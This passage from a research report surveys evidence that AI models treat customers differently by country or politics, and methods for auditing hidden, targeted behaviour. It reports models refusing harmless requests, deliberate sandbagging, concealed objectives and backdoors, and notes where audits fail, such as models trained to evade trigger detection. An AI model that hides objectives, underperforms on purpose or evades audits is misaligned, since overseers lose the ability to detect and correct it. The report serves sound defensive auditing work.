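Small samples can't explain the disagreement about refusals. If the true refusal rate were 45%, ten requests would produce no refusals only about once in 400 attempts. The two teams used different tasks and wording, and evidently one or both mattered a great deal. In a separate set of programming problems, Kroiz and Singh told the model that it worked for a company that promoted Falun Gong, and it solved the problems normally. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

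The authors warned that they might have failed to replicate the result because they had no background in security and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method. A modest effect therefore remains possible, but the replication suggests that customers won't reliably get worse code just because they mention a sensitive group.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026 the American defense contractor Booz Allen tested newer models and a trigger that matters to many more customers, the US government. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the main comparison, the models wrote code either for an unspecified user or for a US federal agency. Booz Allen also gave them 20 requests from fictional US agencies on military and political subjects, some about China and others about Russia.

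| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi K2.5 wrote the most secure code overall, better than Claude's. The best and worst models were both Chinese, and one American model is too few to show how American models behave in general. DeepSeek's newer model barely reacted to the US agency. In CrowdStrike's earlier test, according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients.

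The 130% rise is hard to interpret. It is a rise in a score for the severity or number of flaws, not in the number of unsafe programs, and a large percentage rise can start from a small number. Booz Allen's technical appendix gives no significance tests or margins of error. It describes eight coding tasks, 27 descriptions of the customer and two languages, which makes 2,160 combinations across five models. The company did 3,389 runs in total, fewer than two per combination on average, and scored only 1,016 of them for flaws. It repeated key tests up to 15 times, but the appendix does not give the number of runs behind the 130% figure.

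Although 70% of the runs went unscored, refusal rates averaged about 35% across the five models even on the most sensitive requests, so the refusals cited in the appendix don't seem to explain all the missing scores. Some of the difference may come from tasks that asked the models to audit existing code. Refusals can also distort the comparison. If a model refuses one customer's easier requests, the answers left to grade will contain more flaws even though the model writes no worse.

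The appendix also contradicts itself by stating that every Chinese model refused the China-related requests "in all cases" and complied with the Russian versions, when the company's chart shows refusal rates between 8% and 80%. Eleven of the 20 requests concern China and nine concern Russia, so they do not form ten matching pairs. The two without a counterpart, an app for whistleblowers and one for Uyghurs documenting human rights abuses, are among the most political. The Russian versions are still a useful control because they help distinguish an objection to military work from an objection to work against China.

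Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the evidence was insufficient to establish a cause or to generalize about Chinese models. He also thought the prompts were unnatural, because a government employee asking for code would be unlikely to name an employer such as the FBI. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a best practice in security testing. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible and suggested that a coding agent could get this context from a customer's existing files, since a license notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it.

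Heim's point matters most for customers whose own name is the sensitive word, such as Taiwan. A company in Ohio can avoid mentioning Taiwan to a Chinese model, but the word will appear throughout a Taiwanese ministry's files.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI evaluation services and technology to the US government, and its report recommends that the government ban untrusted foreign models and develop better ways of testing them. However, the company says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. That admission and Kimi's good result make it less likely that the study was simply an advertisement.

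### Testing the code with working attacks

The most informative test of Qwen3-Coder came from the AI company Hirundo in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company ran a compact version of the model on its own and asked it thousands of times for the same web service, in which users log in and store a secret, changing only the customer's name. Hirundo then started each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits. It counted an app as hackable only if an attack succeeded, which avoids most of the arguments about graders.

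The company built 190 apps for each named customer. *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) reports that 70% of the apps for a US defense contractor failed the security test, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. With 190 apps for each, a gap this large would occur by chance 2% to 3% of the time. Comparing these two customers with each other can't show whether the American one got worse code than usual or the Chinese one got better code.

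Hirundo advertises two more gaps. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. The three headline results use different outcomes, customers and prompts, so the company had many comparisons to choose from. The last result also uses smaller groups, with 70 apps per prompt.

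If the gaps are real, they are much smaller than Booz Allen's 130%, although the two companies measured different things and may have used different sizes of the model. They are also small compared with the general weakness of the code. Even the favored Chinese contractor got a hackable app more than half the time, and Uren concludes that anyone using this model would need other safeguards. A ministry that checks all its code for security would catch many of the flaws, whether or not they were linked to the user's country.

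Hirundo also altered the model's weights to remove its political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps disappeared. Hirundo sells this treatment, and a smaller gap could remain that a test of 190 apps would miss. Still, the result is consistent with a connection between the political training and the weaker code. CrowdStrike had already run the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's surrounding software, although Luria presents the Hirundo study as the first proof that such behavior comes from the weights.

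The source of Booz Allen's results is less clear. Its report mentions both hosted and local copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. Heim said that models used online may be more prone to bias.

### Sabotage or side effect

*The Washington Post*, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, offered three possible explanations for CrowdStrike's results. DeepSeek might be sabotaging disfavored groups under government orders. The model's training data might have contained worse code from Tibet than from the United States. Or the model might have learned to associate some groups with rebellion and, without being directed to, given them worse code.

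CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It thinks the insecure code is more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". That training may teach the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, which they call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thinks a similar effect could make the model write code carelessly when a prompt contains those words.

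Heim also considers deliberate triggers technically possible but implausible in the models Booz Allen tested. The pattern of results supports this view. A saboteur would have little reason to make the model do its worst work for the Islamic State, or to let it refuse almost half of Falun Gong's requests, since a customer who is refused can switch to another model. DeepSeek also published the weights, so any expert with enough computing power can search them for triggers.

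An even simpler explanation, from a commenter on Slashdot, is that any irrelevant detail can distract a model, which may use part of its reasoning on whether a to-do list for Falun Gong needs to be special. A fair test therefore needs control phrases that are just as odd but politically harmless. Booz Allen included a football club, a restaurant and a hobby photographer, but customers this ordinary may not distract a model in the same way.

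An unintended flaw in the code is as dangerous to a Tibetan organization as a planned one, but it gives Beijing little leverage. Beijing can't turn the flaw off in return for a concession, and may not know it exists. If CrowdStrike is right, Chinese content rules made the code less secure even though nobody in Beijing had asked for that.

### Country differences without orders

Models from several countries also treat Korean users differently from American ones, apparently without any government having asked for it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 American, Chinese, French and South Korean models on 1,235 dangerous requests involving subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. Professional translators put every request into Korean. For 670 requests, they also replaced American places and institutions with Korean equivalents, which gave four versions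 of each. The team, from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, could therefore separate the effect of a request's language from that of the country it referred to.

Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 for how much dangerous help it contained. Switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and moving the scene from the United States to Korea lowered it by about 4. In English, all 14 models scored lower when the scene was set in Korea. Language had the largest effect, 28 points, on a model from the French company Mistral, and the setting had the largest effect on K-EXAONE, a South Korean model.

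South Korea loses nothing when models give less help with terrorism, but the caution also affected ordinary users. Each dangerous request had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and some models refused the harmless requests up to about twice as often in the Korean versions. A safety official in Seoul with a legitimate question about toxic chemicals might therefore be refused an answer that an American colleague would get. If the official's ministry compared only those two experiences, it could easily suspect the provider of discrimination.

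One likely cause is that many of the dangerous requests had been refined against leading American models, using tricks such as role-play that may not survive translation. When the requests were made directly, without the tricks, the average effect of Korean almost vanished. Models available only as a service, such as Claude and GPT-5.2, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points, while the five open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba complied 6 points more often. The same models can thus appear stricter or more lenient toward Korean users depending on how a tester words the request.

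A ministry looking for interference needs to know how large these ordinary differences are. It can run the same comparison on a reference model, which is a trusted copy or earlier record of the model. If an old, unaltered copy shows the same gap between Korean and English, the gap isn't evidence of a new political decision. The ministry can also compare models from different countries. South Korea has no obvious reason to make its own companies' models refuse Koreans, so a similar gap in those models suggests an innocent cause in foreign ones too.

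### Published rules and hidden degradation

Providers and governments openly treat customers differently by country. Anthropic excludes Chinese companies. According to Booz Allen, China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service available in the country and has approved no leading American model. Uren reported in November 2025 that Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had banned DeepSeek's models from government devices.

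These rules all govern who may use a model. None involves secretly giving a country's users a worse version, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of a provider doing so. The closest confirmed example is still Anthropic's hidden safeguards for Fable 5, which selected requests by subject, not by country.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it has never happened. If a hidden change affected 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, a tester who sent 10,000 ordinary requests would encounter it about three times and still have to recognize those answers as worse than normal.

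The field tests changed the customer's name, the language or the setting in the text of the request, but a provider that wanted to mislead one ministry would more likely target its account. The provider could then answer everyone else normally, including a tester who claimed to be that ministry. To check for this, the ministry would have to send the same requests at the same time from its own account and from one that the provider can't link to the ministry.

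## Laboratory audits for hidden, targeted behavior

The companies that looked for bias in DeepSeek and Qwen did not know beforehand whether the models had any. If a test like theirs finds nothing, either the model is unbiased or the test is too weak to detect the bias. Researchers can check whether a test is weak by planting a trait in a model and asking someone else to find it. Because they know which trait they planted, they can count how often auditors find it. If they include some unaltered models, they can also count false alarms.

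Developers can train a model to behave differently for chosen users or subjects but seem normal otherwise. Auditors' success in finding such behavior has depended largely on whether they could see the model's weights and training data or could only talk to it.

### Anthropic's 2025 exercise

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known exercise, which Anthropic conducted. During training, a separate program called a reward model scores a language model's answers and makes some systematic mistakes. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit those mistakes and to keep quiet about doing so. For example, it recommended bottled water too often.

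*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its secret, and three found it. Between them, the teams could use conversation, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the one team without them failed. Four teams and one model are too few to prove that the data made the difference. Still, like the team that failed, most dependent states lack training data, because providers rarely share it.

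People can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to replay it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agents needed interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data to find the goal. Anthropic had also developed them on this exercise, so they might do worse on a new one.

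### Auditing by conversation

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted traits and was trained not to admit it. Two of the traits resemble what a dependent state might fear. Models with the first subtly favored Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and models with the second gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally.

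An AI agent investigated each model 16 times, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

A similar tool made the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated such people. The agent rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers through chat, but with this tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

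Few ministries could copy this method with a hosted model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their ordinary chat tools as similar to what most APIs offer, and the better tools require more control over the text that reaches the model. An API customer should therefore expect a success rate closer to the 35.5%. Even that figure may be too high, since a real auditor with ten theories still has to work out which one is right.

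How the models were trained affected the agent's success as much as which tools it used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, it did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from those tools. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model deliberately altered by a capable provider.

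Narrower traits can be even harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only converse with the model found nothing unless they knew whom it favored, and little even then.

Audits work much better when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent caught all three and flagged neither of two harmless models.

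### Hidden underperformance

A provider that wanted to degrade a service for one country could make its model perform below its ability on certain tasks. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides its ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the two groups apart.

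The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so reading transcripts and varying the prompts did not distinguish them from a model that was actually weak.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but training sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A government with its own copy of an open-weight model could train it on a few correct examples of the government's own work, which might remove a hidden weakness without revealing whether there was one. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may be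 easier to fix than real ones.

### Reading the activity inside a model

An auditor who has the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity as it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on this activity to recognize behavior such as deception. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when altered models were about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%.

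A probe recognizes bad behavior only while it is happening, so an auditor needs prompts that trigger it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) considers it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have them. This matters less for a ministry that runs its own copy of the model, because it could leave the probe on during daily work and test the model on real requests. False alarms would be a bigger problem. In the sandbagging exercise, probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models but also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits.

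Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's internal activity in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), this approach matched or beat the best conversation-only methods on two of three tasks that involved extracting a secret.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behavior. The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns how the suspect model normally works, but not how it responds to a rare trigger that the prompts don't contain. The researchers then give both models a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how far the models diverge.

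One trait the researchers planted is close to the concern here. The model slanted its policy advice only when a user claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that came close to meeting them scored about 4. This was the weakest signal of the four planted traits, while a trigger about Harry Potter scored 204. The method also ranked politically sensitive prompts well above chance for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose censorship the researchers had not planted.

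The result is a list of suspicious prompts for a person to read, and it depends on which prompts are tested. Haselhorst and colleagues added by hand a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some. A ministry could use its own past requests, which should include prompts that would trigger a trait aimed at its work.

### Searching for triggers

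Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, relies on the tendency of altered models to memorize the examples used to alter them. It prompts a model with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different settings, and the model tends to repeat text from its training. The scanner collects recurring phrases and checks whether any of them draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the behavior.

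Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that found 36 of 41 models altered to give a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models were altered to write insecure code when triggered, and that code varies from one request to the next. The scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of those six. Slanted treaty summaries would vary even more than the code. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't work through an API.

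*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from and a few ordinary fine-tuned versions of that public model, then ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked item was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained models specifically to evade the method, it found none of their triggers, which still worked perfectly.

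The comparison also requires an earlier, trusted version of the model, which a government doesn't have when it downloads a model DeepSeek trained from scratch. Model size is another obstacle. Khilar's main tests used models with well under a billion parameters, and Microsoft's largest had 14 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than Microsoft's largest. Khilar cites other work in which an AUROC-like score for detection from weights alone fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion.

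A model could be triggered by any sign that the user works for a particular government, not just by a fixed phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, when they already knew what behavior the trigger caused. They succeeded with toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

### How much the false alarm rates prove

Several of these tests had no false alarms, but the researchers tried them on very few clean models. If a test flags none of n clean models, the highest false alarm rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

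(1 − p)^n = 0.05

| Test | Altered models found | Clean models flagged | Highest plausible false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Khilar, version for detection | All | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 78% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false when few models are altered. Suppose a government screens 100 models, one of them altered, with a test that catches 88% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It should expect about five false alarms, and only about 15% of its alarms would be real, so it would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

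Sheshadri and colleagues gave every one of their 56 models a planted trait, so their success rates contain no information about false alarms.

### The theoretical limit

Some hidden behavior may be impossible to find with any test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model gives whatever answer the company wants.

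They prove two versions of the limit. The first applies when an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original would be as hard as forging a signature. This version holds for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

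In the second version, the auditor can't tell the altered model from an unaltered one, even with access to the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Both versions assume that the auditor has realistic computing power and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar cites later proofs for image-recognition networks and for some deeper networks.

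Large language models are far more complicated than the networks in the second proof, and developers train them differently. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the limit does not apply when an attacker plants a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the trigger's rule from those examples, so can a defender who has the weights and the same number of labeled examples. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument.

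Kaneko's result is more reassuring about an outsider who tampers with training data than about a provider. The argument doesn't cover a provider that edits the weights directly or controls the randomness in training. Kaneko also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which are usually what an auditor is trying to find.

For most dependent states the first version matters more, but it protects only triggers that someone with the key has planted in the input. A foreign negotiator could conceivably put one in a draft treaty that a ministry then gives to its model. But a trait meant to distort answers to the ministry's everyday requests has to respond to those requests, and the ministry can send as many of them as it likes. The limit therefore rules out any guarantee that a model is clean, but it doesn't make the most useful kinds of interference undetectable.

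A provider of a hosted model hardly needs cryptography anyway, since it can target one customer's account and leave the weights untouched.

### What carries over to a dependent state

Most of these results come from fairly small models in which researchers installed traits through brief additional training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such traits may leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether success with planted traits carries over to naturally occurring ones. This objection is weaker for sabotage, because a provider that wanted to mislead a ministry would also have to install the trait. But a provider could put far more effort into hiding it, and Khilar's experience suggests that a known test is fairly easy to evade.

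Access is the bigger obstacle. Probes, trigger scans and weight comparisons all require a copy of the model, which a state has only if it runs an open-weight model or negotiates access to the weights. A state that uses an ordinary hosted model can test it only through conversation, the weakest way to detect a narrow trait.

A dependent state has an advantage over most laboratory auditors, who start with no idea what they are looking for, because it can often guess who would benefit from interference and which subjects would matter. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a theory is much easier than coming up with the right one. Brazil's trade ministry, for instance, could ask an American model for advice on a tariff dispute with the United States, then change only the name of the other country and compare the answers. The guess could still be wrong, since the beneficiary might be a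 company or a third country, and a difference between the answers might come from a bias that nobody planted.

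## Statistical tests a customer can run on a hosted model

A ministry that doubts its hosted model can usually inspect only the model's answers. But it can collect many answers from the service and from a source it trusts, then calculate whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Since 2024 researchers have built several such tests, mostly to catch companies that advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. The tests are now cheap and fairly reliable for that purpose, but they are much less suited to finding a change aimed at one country, especially in a closed model, because customers have no trusted copy for comparison.

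### Two samples and a distance

A two-sample test compares answers from the hosted service with answers from a reference model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so for any prompt it has a distribution of possible answers, some more likely than others. The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference model have the same distribution. The false alarm rate is how often the test reports a difference when the null hypothesis is true, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size. A low false alarm rate means little unless the power is also known, because a test that never reports a difference has no false alarms.

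To compare the two distributions, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference model, q and q′ are two from the service, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are.

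Suppose a ministry asks whether a tariff clause is binding and accepts only "yes" or "no". The reference model says yes 80% of the time and the service 60%. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. So

MMD = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

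If the two distributions were the same, the distance between them would be zero, but the ministry has only samples, which differ a little by chance. To account for this, it can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is statistically significant. With ten answers from each source, eight yeses against six would not be significant, because 63% of shuffles produce a gap at least that large. With 100 answers from each, 80 against 60 would be convincing, because fewer than one shuffle in 200 produces a gap at least that large.

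For longer texts, Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or word fragment). With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models altered to put a hidden statistical mark in their text. In the summer of 2024, they ran it on 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

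Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and tested it with Wikipedia passages. The test had a better than even chance of detecting the change after one pass through the training data. A provider that fine-tuned a model to mislead a ministry about tariffs might therefore leave traces in the model's answers on other subjects. But lighter fine-tuning methods change the weights much less, and a system prompt that the provider adds only to requests about tariffs would leave no trace in those other answers.

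### Honest providers that look dishonest

The MMD test repeats each prompt many times, which a provider might notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead sends 100 ordinary-looking prompts once each. A local copy of the model answers every prompt 100 times. The test scores all the answers by how predictable their words are to that copy, then ranks the service's answer to each prompt among the 100 local ones. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. If too many fall near one end, the models probably differ.

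Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model, from none to all. Average power over that range was 86–90% for hidden prompts that removed a model's safeguards, 39–64% for 4-bit quantization, and only 5–13% for 8-bit quantization. They cite other work showing that providers can evade detection by replacing the model for only some requests.

Small formatting differences can also cause false alarms. An endpoint run by Hugging Face left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged it every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

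System prompts are a bigger problem because they can trigger false alarms. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of five open-weight models fixed and tested each with three different system messages: a single space, one sentence telling the model to be helpful, and a short customer service script. Any report of a swapped model in these 15 cases was therefore a false alarm. The MMD test raised ten and the rank test eight. Adding a single space was enough to make the MMD test raise a false alarm for three of the five models.

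Wang and colleagues' own test measures which tools a model chooses, rather than analyzing its text. Many hosted models can operate other software, for instance to send an email. The test offers a model several interchangeable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and counts how often it picks each one. Models have stable preferences among these tools, which a system prompt rarely changes. The test gave one false positive in the same 15 trials and distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. It takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

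A dependent state might not want a test this tolerant, because a test that ignores system prompts would probably miss one that told the model to play down objections to a trade agreement. The token count that a provider reports with each answer may be more useful. If it is higher than the customer's own count, someone has probably added text to the request. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and 44% did not match the model's official format. However, the customer needs to know how the model divides text into tokens, and a provider could hide an instruction by leaving it out of the count.

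### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) accepts a range of setups as honest, because honest companies choose different default prompts, penalties for repetition, and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the wording is). These choices tend to shift all of a service's answers together. But a provider that sends a tenth of requests to a cheaper model adds a few answers that look odd beside the rest.

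The customer needs a local copy of the advertised model, which measures how surprising it finds each answer's words. The score is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer that is 40 units more surprising than expected scores 4 if the standard deviation is 10. The test then looks for the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the shift that all the answers share, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model locally in 16 to 19 acceptable setups and chose a number that none of them would exceed more than 5% of the time. The limit came to between five and eight answers out of 200.

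Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 endpoints that had no known peculiarities, such as heavy quantization or an added system prompt. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%, which was within the 10% limit they had set. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests gave the test at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. The median chance was 99%. The MMD and rank tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest setups, had no power to detect substitution at this rate. An audit took a few minutes on one processor and cost less than 16 cents in API fees.

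In one of the 16 combinations, though, API-TAIL also had zero power, even with twice as many requests. The substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model, hosted by its developer and writing long answers. A degraded version of the same model could be at least as hard to detect as an older one.

### What these audits would miss

All these tests compare the hosted model with a reference. The rank test and API-TAIL need a local copy of the model, so they can't be used on closed models. The MMD test and the tool test need only reference answers from a source the customer trusts, so a ministry that buys a closed model from a reseller can compare it with the developer's official service. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models from OpenAI, and all nine matched. But a ministry that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic can get a reference only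 from the company it distrusts.

The tests are also mostly designed to detect a different model. A provider that wanted to mislead a trade ministry could keep the same model and tell it to leave one kind of clause out of its summaries. Each summary might still resemble the model's normal output. If the provider selected requests by subject, 200 general questions might not include any that it had tampered with. The power of API-TAIL at 10% substitution assumes that the provider picks requests at random.

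A ministry can partly solve this by changing what the kernel compares. Gao and colleagues note that it can compare whether answers pass a check instead of how they are worded. For example, the ministry could write a realistic draft agreement with 30 known obligations and check which ones each summary mentions. The test would then compare omission rates and ignore harmless differences in style. The ministry would still need to know how often an honest service omits obligations.

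### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference. For example, a ministry can send a fixed set of prompts in January, store the answers, and send the same prompts in July. Comparing the two sets of answers reveals changes that affect every customer as well as those that affect only the ministry. It can't reveal interference that began before January, because the stored answers would already reflect it.

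For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities that some services return with an answer, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. These contain much more information than the token itself. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Monitoring one endpoint for a year costs about 14 cents.

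They found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Of the four companies they asked about earlier changes, two did not answer and two would not give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, so many customers can't use this method.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests a later method, which needs only the model's text output, on 131 endpoints. The method looks for prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can make one token likelier, after which only that token appears. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services.

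Both methods react to almost any change, including new chips or server software, and neither can distinguish these from a new model. Harmless changes could therefore trigger frequent alarms. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI returns with its answers to identify the system's configuration. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of the six model names they followed had a stable configuration, not even those with a fixed date. Yet the hourly monitoring in 2025 had found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. The two studies may have covered different periods, or many configuration changes may barely affect the answers.

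A ministry therefore has to know how much its measurements vary when the model has not changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) begins with a "null test", questioning the same model twice and comparing the results. On one set of 180 questions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The AI system that graded the answers caused at most 16% of the variation, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. The set consisted of 30 questions, each worded six ways, and Kaplan counted it as 30 independent pieces of evidence because different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers.

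Kaplan also found that a model's settings can hide a change. He fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then tested whether the model tried to gain resources or influence that its task didn't require. With reasoning switched on, it behaved like a model he had trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. A ministry that tests its model with long reasoning but uses a faster setting for daily work could miss such a change.

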